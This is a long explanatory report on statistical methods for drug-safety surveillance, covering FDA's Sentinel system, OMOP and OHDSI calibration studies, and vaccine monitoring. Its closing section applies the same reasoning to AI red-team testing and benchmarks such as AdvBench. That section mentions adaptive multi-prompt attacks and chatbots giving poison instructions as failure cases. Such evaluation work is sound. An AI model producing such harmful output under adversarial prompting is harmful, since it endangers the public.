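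Sentinel's active members make up about 38% of the US population. If a drug's new users are spread evenly across the population and start at a constant rate, the time needed depends on the drug's popularity:

| New US users per year | New users per year in Sentinel | Time to reach 25,000 | Time to reach 235,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 380,000 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 200,000 | 76,000 | 4 months | 3 years |
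| 50,000 | 19,000 | 16 months | 12 years |
| 10,000 | 3,800 | 7 years | 62 years |

The FDA required at least 25,000 new users for its first searches for unsuspected harms. Actual waits are longer than those in the table, because sales usually start slowly, patients must be followed over time, and claims take time to reach the database.

Wrong diagnosis codes further increase the number of users a study needs. If another 1 in 10,000 people in each group has a false record of the event, the apparent risks are 3 and 2 in 10,000. The risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, and the study needs about 393,000 users per group.

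### Matched groups of new users

Researchers can reduce confounding in four steps:

1. Find new users, such as people with no prescription for either drug in the previous six months. Long-term users are a poor choice because those who had an early reaction have often stopped.
2. Use each patient's earlier records to estimate a propensity score, which is the probability e that a patient with those characteristics would receive the new drug instead of the comparison drug. The usual model is ln[e/(1 − e)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where the x's are characteristics such as age and earlier diagnoses.
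3. Pair each user of the new drug with a comparison patient who has nearly the same score, and drop patients without a match.
4. Follow both groups and compare how often the event occurs.

In the invented example below, the drug is harmless. The event occurs in 1 in 100 high-risk patients and 1 in 1,000 low-risk patients, but 60% of the new drug's users are high-risk, versus 20% of the comparison group.

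| | New drug | Comparison drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 64 of 10,000 | 28 of 10,000 | 2.3 |
| Matched patients | 24 of 6,000 | 24 of 6,000 | 1.0 |

Matching removes the false association but discards 40% of the patients. Weighting can keep them all by counting each user of the new drug 1/e times and each comparison patient 1/(1 − e) times. Neither method balances characteristics missing from the records. If smokers are more likely to get the new drug and claims rarely include smoking status, the groups will still have different smoking rates.

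### Comparing patients with themselves

A self-controlled design compares two periods in the same patient's life, such as the first week after a vaccination and a later three-week period. Sex, genes and other fixed characteristics cannot distort the result because they are the same in both periods.

Only patients who had the event contribute information. If the risk period lasts w₁ days, the control period lasts w₂ days and the drug multiplies the risk by R, the probability that a case falls in the risk period is

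R × w₁ / (R × w₁ + w₂)

If the risk period after vaccination lasts 7 days and the comparison period lasts 21, the expected share of cases in the risk period is 25% for a harmless vaccine and 77% for one that multiplies the risk by ten. Comparing the two periods works well for sudden events that follow soon after a short exposure. It works poorly for harms that develop slowly, and it needs an adjustment if the background rate changes between the periods, as it can in growing infants.

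### Testing repeatedly as data arrive

Regulators want to find harms quickly, so they may repeat an analysis whenever new data arrive. If each analysis uses an ordinary 5% significance test, ten equally spaced analyses of a harmless drug have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT) keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. If c cases have occurred and μ would be expected without an effect, its score when c is larger than μ is

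c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold that depends on how long monitoring will last. If monitoring ends when 10 cases would be expected, the threshold is about 3.47. The table compares the cases needed for an alarm with those needed in a single planned test:

| Expected cases so far | Cases needed in a single test | Cases needed with maxSPRT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
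| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 |

In exchange for the higher threshold, regulators can act early on a large harm. If a drug raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, an average of five cases would occur among 5,000 users instead of the expected 0.5, and four would be enough to trigger the alarm. This version of the test assumes that the background rate is known, while another uses cases in a comparison group or control period instead.

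Sentinel's standard tools can now repeat matched-cohort and self-controlled analyses in this way. The FDA demonstrated the approach on Covid-19 treatments.

### Scanning thousands of outcomes

The methods described so far start from a suspected harm. To look for unsuspected harms, Sentinel uses TreeScan, free software that arranges diagnosis codes in a tree, from broad groups down to specific diagnoses. It scores each group and diagnosis by how far the number of cases exceeds the number expected.

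In the earlier invented trial with 18 bleeding cases on the drug and 4 on placebo, the five separate bleeding terms would score between 0.5 and 2.1, and the branch that combines them would score 4.8. An analyst using the software therefore does not have to guess the right grouping in advance.

To allow for the thousands of comparisons, TreeScan simulates many data sets in which the drug has no effect and records the highest score in each. With 999 simulations, a score from the real data is significant at the 5% level if at most 49 of these highest scores equal or exceed it.

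The FDA tried the method in 2022 on semaglutide, the migraine drug erenumab and filgrastim-sndz, which raises white blood cell counts. The semaglutide alerts included nausea and constipation, which are known reactions, but also obesity and sleep apnoea, which many users have before treatment. Erenumab triggered an alert for a group of blood vessel disorders in the brain, but reviewers examined the patients' histories and found little reason to suspect the drug.

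The FDA then made these scans routine and ran them on five more products. Two scans led to formal safety reviews, both of which the agency closed at the preliminary stage, so the method has not yet found a new harm that led to a label change. This may be because the drugs had no large unknown harms, but the scans could also have missed rare ones. With 25,000 users and a known background rate, even a test for one suspected event would have only about a 38% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000. A scan of thousands of outcomes would have a lower chance.

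### Intussusception after rotavirus vaccination

A study of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq shows what these records can add to a very large trial. Merck's REST trial had ruled out a risk as concentrated as RotaShield's but could not detect a much smaller one. In a 2014 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Yih and colleagues used data from three health plans in Mini-Sentinel, Sentinel's pilot programme. The data covered about 1.28 million doses of RotaTeq, including 507,874 first doses.

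The researchers used billing codes to find possible cases of intussusception and medical records to confirm them. Their main self-controlled analysis compared the first 7 and first 21 days after vaccination with days 22 to 42, and adjusted for the rise in the background rate with age.

There were 1.5 excess cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in the 21 days after the first dose (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). In the first 7 days, the excess was 1.1 (0.3 to 2.7). A second analysis, which compared vaccinated and unvaccinated time, found an excess of 1.2 per 100,000 over 21 days. There was no significant increase after later doses.

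The main estimate is equivalent to about eight extra cases among half a million infants. This is roughly a seventh of the excess estimated for RotaShield, and the upper bound is only a third of the RotaShield estimate. The FDA added the finding to RotaTeq's label in 2013, and vaccination continued. The study included only 53,638 first doses of another vaccine, Rotarix, too few to draw a firm conclusion about that vaccine's risk.

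### Drug studies that informed decisions

In 2016, the FDA approved ustekinumab, a drug that suppresses part of the immune system, for Crohn's disease. Serious infections were a known concern, and the agency decided to study them in ARIA instead of ordering the manufacturer to do so. After the study, the FDA concluded that the existing label described the risk adequately and took no further action.

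Sentinel also helped end a restriction on clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that does not respond to other treatments. Clozapine can cause a dangerous fall in neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. From 2015, a safety programme required regular blood tests and proof that patients had been tested. For a review that began in 2023, the FDA used Sentinel to measure clozapine use, compliance with testing and how often neutrophil counts fell. Software that reads clinical notes helped reviewers find and describe affected patients. In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that documenting and verifying the tests was unnecessary for safe use. The programme ended in June 2025.

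Sometimes the initial suspicion comes from a single case, such as a published report of severe low blood sugar in an infant taking the beta-blocker nadolol for a benign blood vessel growth. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how doctors prescribed beta-blockers to children and how often low blood sugar followed. The results, together with spontaneous reports, published cases and poison-centre data, led to a new warning for the whole class.

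### What 784 analyses led to

From 2022 to 2024, the FDA worked on 86 Sentinel studies. In 17 of them, it concluded that no regulatory action was needed. Sentinel data contributed to four label changes, five reviews of approval applications and one product withdrawal. The agency also presented results at two advisory committee meetings.

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry, gives totals since 2016:

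| Outcome of Sentinel analyses since 2016 | Number |
|---|---|
| Completed analyses | 784 |
| Contributions to safety surveillance after approval | 46 |
| Label changes | 12 |
| Advisory committee presentations | 8 |
| Contributions to reviews of approval applications | 8 |
| Drug safety communications | 4 |
| Contributions to ending mandatory safety programmes | 2 |
| Product withdrawals | 1 |

The ratio of twelve label changes to 784 analyses may understate Sentinel's usefulness, because one study can involve many analyses, and many analyses only count users or measure background rates. A study that finds no increase in risk can also be useful. Sentinel was one of several sources of evidence in most of these decisions, so the totals do not show how many harms would have gone undiscovered without it.

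### When the FDA judges the system insufficient

By law, the FDA may require a company to study a serious risk after approval only if the agency finds that spontaneous reports and ARIA are insufficient. The agency therefore has to assess whether ARIA is sufficient for each such risk, usually while it is still reviewing the drug.

Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA found ARIA insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns (60%), according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)* reports that the agency used ARIA to evaluate the other 133 and had closed 54 of those evaluations. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA made another 134 findings of insufficiency, 125 of them before approval.

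The table shows the most common reasons in 2022–2024, along with sample size. It leaves out concerns about pregnancy outcomes, and one concern can have several reasons.

| Reason | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Missing structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes cannot identify the condition adequately | 43 |
| No validated method of finding cases from codes | 25 |
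| Information appears only in doctors' notes or other free text | 25 |
| Follow-up too short | 25 |
| Necessary link to another data source unavailable | 21 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

Too few patients, the main limit on trials, was among the least common reasons the FDA judged Sentinel's ARIA system insufficient. More claims from the same insurers would not solve most of the other problems. The FDA can also set a high standard for the data. A validated method of identifying progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, from claims was right about 90% of the time (confidence interval 82% to 98%). The agency still judged ARIA insufficient for eight concerns about the infection because it wanted medical records or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the intended users of the drugs.

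Drug companies told the FDA in December 2025 that they expected ARIA to be sufficient more often as it matured. They also asked for clearer explanations of the agency's judgements and more access to the data. The companies have a financial interest, since they can be required to run their own study if ARIA is found insufficient. The FDA replied that most causes of insufficiency lay in claims data and gaps in methods, and that work with a newer database had shown many of them could be solved. That database links claims to clinical records, but it covers only about 25 million people, so it is less suited to studying very rare events. The agency later called parts of the companies' proposal infeasible.

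### Sentinel 3.0 and its funding

The FDA plans to replace the current arrangement with Sentinel 3.0. In November 2025, it told companies that all data would move to a central platform, where FDA staff could run analyses directly. The platform would include more laboratory results and clinical notes.

In March 2026 the FDA was still researching the market. Its *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* sets out a revised plan with three contracts. One contractor would obtain and license data from many sources, another would operate a government-owned platform, and a third would provide scientific support.

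The FDA gave Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a noncompetitive contract to keep the existing system running. HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026) lists the contract's value as up to $31.7 million. The initial period ran from 29 March to 28 September 2026, with a possible extension to 28 September 2027.

Part of Sentinel's money comes from fees that drug companies pay under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress renews every five years. For the next period, PDUFA VIII, the FDA asked for enough money to maintain Sentinel but not expand it. It also proposed using some of that money to pay ten staff to do work that contractors do now. In January 2026, the FDA and the companies agreed in principle on resources and settled the wording on "concept briefs", short outlines of planned safety studies that companies could send to the agency for early comment.

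The FDA published the proposed PDUFA VIII commitments in August. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) says they would continue to devote fees to drug safety and improve the tools for identifying adverse events. Public comments closed on 16 October, and the agency must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The current programme expires on 30 September 2027, two days after the last possible date of the bridge contract.

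### DARWIN EU

The European Medicines Agency set up a similar network, DARWIN EU, in 2022, coordinated from Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. By 2025 it had about 30 data partners and records on roughly 180 million patients. Its partners also keep their own data, so Europe is expanding the kind of distributed network that the FDA plans to leave. Many of the records come from family doctors and hospitals and can contain clinical details missing from insurance claims. But health systems differ between countries, and a family doctor's records may omit drugs that a hospital gave. Many of DARWIN EU's early studies measured disease rates or how doctors used drugs, not whether a drug caused harm.

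## Testing surveillance methods on drugs whose effects are known

Confidence intervals from searches of insurance records account only for chance. Confounding or wrong diagnosis codes can shift a whole interval away from the true value, and adding patients then narrows the interval without moving it closer.

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) tried to measure the size of these errors. It began in 2008 as a public-private partnership, according to *Analysis of treatment pathways for three chronic diseases using OMOP CDM*, and drug companies helped pay for it. Its researchers ran standard methods on drugs whose effects they believed they knew, and counted the wrong answers.

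### The main experiment

Madigan, Stang and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies*, describe OMOP's main experiment. It covered four events: acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and upper gastrointestinal bleeding. The researchers assembled 165 positive controls, which are pairs where the drug is believed to cause the event, and 234 negative controls, where it is believed to have no effect. For example, the allergy drug loratadine was a negative control for bleeding. They used three kinds of evidence:

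| Evidence | Positive control | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| US product label | Event appears among the warnings | Event appears nowhere |
| The reference book *Drug-Induced Diseases* | Lists the drug as a cause | Does not list it |
| Published studies | No adequately powered study refutes the effect | No adequately powered study suggests one |

Four of the five databases held insurance claims and one held electronic health records. The smallest covered 1.2 million people and the largest 46.5 million. The researchers tested seven families of methods with 1,318 combinations of settings, such as how long after the last dose an event still counts. They used a drug-event pair only if the database had enough data to detect a relative risk of 1.25.

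### Telling harmful drugs from harmless ones

A useful method should give higher risk ratios to positive controls than to negative ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive control has a higher risk ratio than a randomly chosen negative control. If three positive controls have risk ratios of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1, and two negative controls have 1.3 and 0.9, the positive control is higher in five of the six pairings. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

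The table shows the AUC of the best method for each event.

| Event | Best AUC, range across databases | Best method (number of databases) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.82–1.00 | Self-controlled cohort (3), self-controlled case series (2) |
| Upper gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.82–0.89 | Self-controlled cohort (3), self-controlled case series (1), temporal pattern discovery (1) |
| Heart attack | 0.80–0.89 | Self-controlled cohort (4), temporal pattern discovery (1) |
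| Acute liver injury | 0.76–0.84 | Self-controlled cohort (5) |

All three winning methods compare patients with themselves at different times. Case-control studies and disproportionality analysis often had AUCs close to 0.5.

A method with an AUC of 0.84 can produce far more false alarms than real findings when few of the pairs under study are harmful. If the logarithms of the estimates follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless pairs would catch about 41% of harmful ones. A search of 1,000 pairs with 10 real harms would find about four of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

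The figures in the table are also probably too high, because each comes from the best of many settings, and the researchers chose that setting using the same controls they scored it on. The perfect score came from the smallest database, where few pairs had enough data. Prescribing habits may also favour self-controlled methods. Doctors who know that a drug causes bleeding avoid giving it to patients who have recently bled, so its users have unusually few bleeds before treatment and the later increase looks larger. Part of the difference between events may come from the choice of controls. Most positive controls for kidney injury and bleeding had support from randomised trials, but most of those for liver injury and heart attacks rested on case reports.

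### How often the intervals were right

Checking whether a confidence interval contains the true effect requires knowing that effect. The researchers therefore used only negative controls, for which they assumed a relative risk of 1. About 95% of the intervals should have included 1. The table averages the published results over events and databases.

| Method | Comparison | Intervals that included 1 |
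|---|---|---|
| Self-controlled case series | Each patient's time on and off the drug | 76% |
| Case-control | Earlier drug use in people with and without the event | 63% |
| New-user cohort | New users and similar patients not on the drug | 50% |
| Longitudinal gamma Poisson shrinker | Users and the general population, with shrinkage | 43% |
| Self-controlled cohort | Event rates before and after users start the drug | 28% |
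| Temporal pattern discovery | Observed and expected events in two periods | 23% |
| Disproportionality analysis | Drug and event pairs in health records | 19% |

The self-controlled cohort ranked drugs best in 15 of the 20 combinations of event and database, but most of its intervals missed the true risk ratio. Ranking depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method that doubled every true risk ratio would still rank the drugs perfectly. The 76% for the self-controlled case series may overstate its accuracy, because every version tested pulled its estimates towards no effect, which is the right answer for a negative control.

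Larger databases made the intervals less reliable. All seven methods did worse in the database of 46.5 million people than in the one of 1.2 million. For the new-user cohort, the share of intervals that contained the true effect fell from 59% in the smaller database to 42% in the larger one. This happened because having more patients narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

### The same analysis in ten databases

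Madigan, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the impact of database heterogeneity on observational study results*, ran identical analyses of 53 drug and event pairs in ten databases.

| Result across the ten databases | Cohort design | Self-controlled case series |
|---|---|---|
| Significant harm in one database and significant protection in another | 11 of 53 (21%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Same direction and significance throughout | 9 of 53 (17%) | 5 of 53 (9%) |

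A drug can affect different populations differently, but it is unlikely that a fifth or more of these drugs really protected one population and harmed another. For those pairs, a researcher with access to only one database could have published either conclusion. Changing the settings within a single design can also change the result, according to Madigan, Ryan and Schuemie (2013), in *Does design matter?*

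### Empirical calibration

If a method is biased, its results for negative controls show by roughly how much. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, use them to correct the p-value of the drug under study:

1. Run the same analysis on a set of negative controls. Record the logarithm of each risk ratio, yᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ.
2. Assume that the systematic errors follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each yᵢ then has mean μ and variance σ² + sᵢ². Choose the μ and σ that make the observed results most likely.
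3. For the drug under study, with log risk ratio y and standard error s, calculate

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

and look up the p-value for z as usual. An ordinary test sets μ and σ to zero.

Researchers can use the same numbers to calculate a calibrated interval for the log risk ratio, (y − μ) ± 1.96 × √(σ² + s²), if the systematic error does not depend on the drug's true effect. OHDSI's software guide *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals* describes this approach and a second one, which estimates how the error changes with the true effect. The second approach uses artificial positive controls, created for example by adding simulated cases to the data for a harmless drug.

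Schuemie and colleagues repeated two published studies in new databases, one linking the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury and the other linking a class of antidepressants to upper gastrointestinal bleeding. For the second, they tested sertraline, a drug in that class. The table shows the calculation using their rounded figures.

| | Isoniazid, cohort design | Sertraline, case-control design |
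|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 4.0 (2.7–6.0) | 2.2 (1.9–2.5) |
| y and s | 1.39 and 0.20 | 0.79 and 0.07 |
| μ and σ from negative controls | −0.05 and 0.54 | 0.90 and 0.35 |
| Ordinary z | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| Calibrated z | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Calibrated p-value | 0.01 | 0.75 (published: 0.71) |
| Calibrated odds ratio (95% interval) | 4.2 (1.4–13) | 0.9 (0.4–1.8) |

A μ of 0.90 means that the average harmless drug had an odds ratio of about 2.5 in the same analysis, higher than sertraline's, even though sertraline's ordinary result looks overwhelming. This does not show that sertraline is safe, because the calibrated interval still allows an 80% increase in the odds of bleeding.

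Before calibration, the cohort analysis gave significant results for 17 of 34 negative controls. The case-control analysis and the self-controlled case series each gave significant results for 33 of 46. Calibrating each control with an error distribution fitted to the others reduced these numbers to 2 for the cohort analysis, 5 for the case-control analysis and 3 for the self-controlled case series.

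Schuemie and colleagues then extracted risk estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies of medical treatments, and 82% of the estimates were statistically significant. If the methods had no average bias but a σ of 0.25, only 38% of the estimates would remain significant, so about 54% of the significant findings would no longer be significant. If μ and σ were both 0.5, only 14% of the estimates would remain significant. These error distributions are assumptions rather than measurements of each study's bias, and a finding that loses significance may still be true.

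### Objections and replies

Some of the controls may be misclassified. *Evidence of misclassification of drug event associations* points out that when only case reports linked a drug to an event, OMOP counted the pair as positive if *Drug-Induced Diseases* cited the reports and as negative if it did not. Of 233 negative controls, 21 failed OMOP's own criteria, and another 19 had case reports. Harmful drugs among the negative controls would make a method look more biased than it is. Schuemie and colleagues reply that a few mistakes would hardly change their results. The numbers support this. Even if all 40 doubtful pairs were real reactions, a similar share of the 46 bleeding controls would be about 8, far fewer than the 33 that were significant.

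A harder problem is that errors measured on some drugs may not apply to another. Calibration assumes that the new drug's bias comes from the same distribution as the controls' biases. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* calls this assumption exchangeability. Suppose doctors give a new painkiller mainly to patients with a history of ulcers. Its users would bleed more often for that reason alone, and controls such as loratadine would not reveal this. Schuemie and colleagues accept that controls must share the kinds of bias that could affect the drug under study. For example, other foods would probably make good controls in a study of diet, but the last digit of a person's postcode would not.

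*Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) adds that empirical calibration is valid only if the biases follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance researchers can estimate correctly. Schuemie and colleagues had already tried more flexible distributions and found no improvement. *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, a published response by Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, describes calibration as a way to reduce the risk of systematic error. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* reports simulations in which calibration worked best against unmeasured confounding and worse when the controls were unsuitable.

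Critics can also object that OMOP applied the same settings to every drug, whereas a careful researcher would choose the design and comparison group for each question. A case-control study of bleeding, for example, is a poor way to assess drugs that treat ulcers or anaemia. When Schuemie and colleagues removed six such drugs from the bleeding controls, μ fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and σ from 0.35 to 0.22. The average harmless drug still had an odds ratio of about 2.1, so the six drugs explained only a small part of the bias. Schuemie and colleagues also argue for keeping such drugs as controls, since researchers cannot know every bias that affects a new drug.

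Calibration also makes real harms harder to detect. With the cohort design's σ of 0.54, an odds ratio would have to exceed about 2.7 to be significant, however many patients were in the study. The drug in the earlier heart attack example raises the risk from 5 to 6 in 1,000, a ratio of only 1.2. Even with a σ of 0.25 and unlimited patients, a study of that drug would have only about an 11% chance of a significant result. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say the better remedy is to design studies with less bias. Using an uncalibrated test would not solve the problem if it also flagged half of harmless drugs.

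### OHDSI and its network

OMOP's work continued in Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international collaboration that uses OMOP's common data format. As in Sentinel, the partners keep their own records and all run the same program. *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis* used nine of the partners' databases, eight American and one Korean, with about 300 million patient records in total.

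The network also lets researchers study thousands of questions at once and publish every answer, which prevents them from selecting only the striking ones. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* compared results from four databases for 2,570 combinations of two treatments and an outcome. It measured disagreement between the databases with I², the share of the variation between them that chance does not explain. I² was below 25% for 58% of the combinations before calibration and for 83% afterwards. Some of that improvement is automatic, because calibration widens the intervals and wider intervals overlap more.

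Other researchers have looked for controls backed by firmer evidence. *Using public clinical trial reports to probe non-experimental causal inference methods* builds a reference set from clinical trial results. In insurance claims data, adjusting for differences between patients made it much easier to recover the trials' findings, and matching on propensity scores worked particularly well for large effects.

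### Vaccine-safety methods

Regulators often check a new vaccine by comparing the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected from earlier years. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, tested this method and several others on past vaccines in four US databases. Their negative controls were 93 outcomes that vaccines are not believed to cause.

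In one test, 14 people bruised a toe within 28 days of 156,467 vaccinations against the 2009 pandemic flu, compared with 3.4 expected from the year before. The rate ratio was 4.08 (2.30 to 6.62), and the maxSPRT score was 9.12, above the alarm threshold of 1.73. A self-controlled case series on the same records gave a ratio of 1.07 (0.59 to 1.81). MaxSPRT limits false alarms caused by chance, but it does not correct for differences in how often people visit a doctor or how doctors record minor injuries.

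Across all the controls, self-controlled designs had the least bias, while comparisons with earlier years and case-control studies tended to overstate risks. Cohort studies overstated or understated risks depending on how the researchers chose the unvaccinated group. If its members had just visited a doctor, they were probably sicker than average, and the vaccine looked protective. The vaccine tended to look harmful if follow-up began on a random day.

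To measure how quickly each method would find a real harm, the researchers multiplied the negative controls' estimates by 1.5, 2 or 4. After calibration, the self-controlled case series detected small increases fastest, while comparisons with earlier years did well for fourfold increases. The researchers had planned to report how long each method took to detect 80% of the artificial harms, but almost none reached that target, so they lowered it to 50%. Multiplying the estimates assumes that the bias does not depend on the size of the harm.

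Expected rates are even less reliable when they come from a different database. *Characterizing the incidence of adverse events of special interest for COVID-19 vaccines*, an OHDSI study in eight countries, found large differences in event rates between insurance claims and health records, even with identical definitions. It recommends comparing rates within a single database.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

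Recent studies give mixed evidence on how reliable health records have become. In 2025, an OHDSI team repeated an earlier study of lung disease in people taking GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide. Their paper, *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, reports estimates consistent with those of the original study, but one of the additional databases showed no effect. The team did not try a self-controlled design.

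*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) shows how much a small bias can matter in a large study. Systematic error alone would put 95% of the hazard ratios for unrelated outcomes (negative controls) between 0.88 and 1.18, a much narrower range than in OMOP's examples. Yet before calibration, 10 of the 22 negative controls were significant at a strict significance threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of them was significant, and neither were the results for any of the eight skin diseases under study. With systematic error of that size, a study with unlimited patients would have about a 68% chance of detecting a true hazard ratio of 1.2.

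*Negative controls and how to use them*, a 2026 guidance paper, covers calibration and another correction that pairs a negative control exposure with a negative control outcome. If only unmeasured confounding can connect them, the strength of their association shows how much confounding there is, and researchers can adjust the main analysis for it.

The FDA is developing negative-control methods for Sentinel in two projects that grew out of requests from drug companies. In November 2025 it told the companies that both projects were on schedule to finish by 30 September 2027 but had not yet produced any specific lessons.

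## What a clean safety test of an AI model proves

Like drug makers, companies that release AI models can test a product far less often than people will use it. A developer might test a chatbot 10,000 times before release, and the public might then use it a billion times. If the chatbot passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, so a billion uses could still produce up to 300,000 failures.

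To apply the rule, the developer first has to decide what counts as one trial, such as one prompt (the text a user sends) with the model's response, or one completed task. The event is a response that counts as a failure under a stated scoring rule, such as working instructions for making a poison. The failure rate depends on which uses of the model are included. A model might give such instructions in 1 in 10 million ordinary conversations but in 1 in 50 conversations with people who are trying to get them.

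Published results sometimes leave unclear what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a test of Anthropic's model Claude 2 with 328 harmful prompts and five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had led to a response worse than a refusal, a rate of 1.2% (confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But each of those four prompts could have led to between one and five harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, and anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 could have been harmful. The trial can also be unclear in adaptive attacks. If an expert sends a model 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial.

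### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers met this limit long before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no other information about the program, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

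After a test with no failures, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is only 50%. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long NASA would have to test a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

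The best-known later example is RAND's *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

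### Bounds for public benchmarks

Kaur applies Hanley and Lippman-Hand's result to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest set in the review has 2,100. The table gives the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result and the chance of a clean result at three true failure rates.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound | Chance of passing at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
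|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses would fail a million times in a billion uses, yet it would probably pass AdvBench without a failure. The 2,100-question set would catch at least one failure 88% of the time if its questions measured the same behaviour. But they are multiple-choice questions about safety, so a perfect score would not directly establish an upper limit on the rate of harmful responses.

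In Kaur's view, benchmarks still work well for detecting failures that affect about 1 in 100 uses, and developers can calculate in advance what they could claim from a clean result.

### A clean result against one failure

Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with the evidence from a single failure. Suppose a model fails either at rate p or at half that rate. A clean result in n tests is more likely at the lower rate, by a factor of

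[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

The corresponding factor for one failure comes from the probability of exactly one failure at each rate. The table gives these factors for Kaur's results from 520 prompts.

| The two possible rates | Factor for no failures | Factor for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 14, favours the lower rate | 6.8, favours the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 or 1 in 400 | 3.7, favours the lower rate | 1.8, favours the lower rate |
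| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 1.3, favours the lower rate | 1.5, favours the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 1.03, favours the lower rate | 1.9, favours the higher rate |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate and weaker below it. But at 1 in 100, the worse model would fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure also favours the better model. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only if the higher rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

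A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can produce the harmful output, but no number of clean tests can rule that output out.

### Related prompts

The bounds above assume independent tests, but the authors of benchmarks often write many prompts from one template or reword the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

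1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 174 to about 1 in 51.

Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. For a clean result with the same correlation, that model gives an effective sample of about 257 and a bound of about 1 in 86. If all the prompts in a family gave the same result, the 520 prompts would count as only 21. Developers can estimate the correlation only if some tests fail, so after a clean result they have to assume a value or take one from another AI model.

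### Test prompts and real use

Littlewood and Strigini accepted test results as evidence about real use only if the test inputs were statistically representative of it. Public benchmarks are not representative of ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but only about 0.06 against the real queries.

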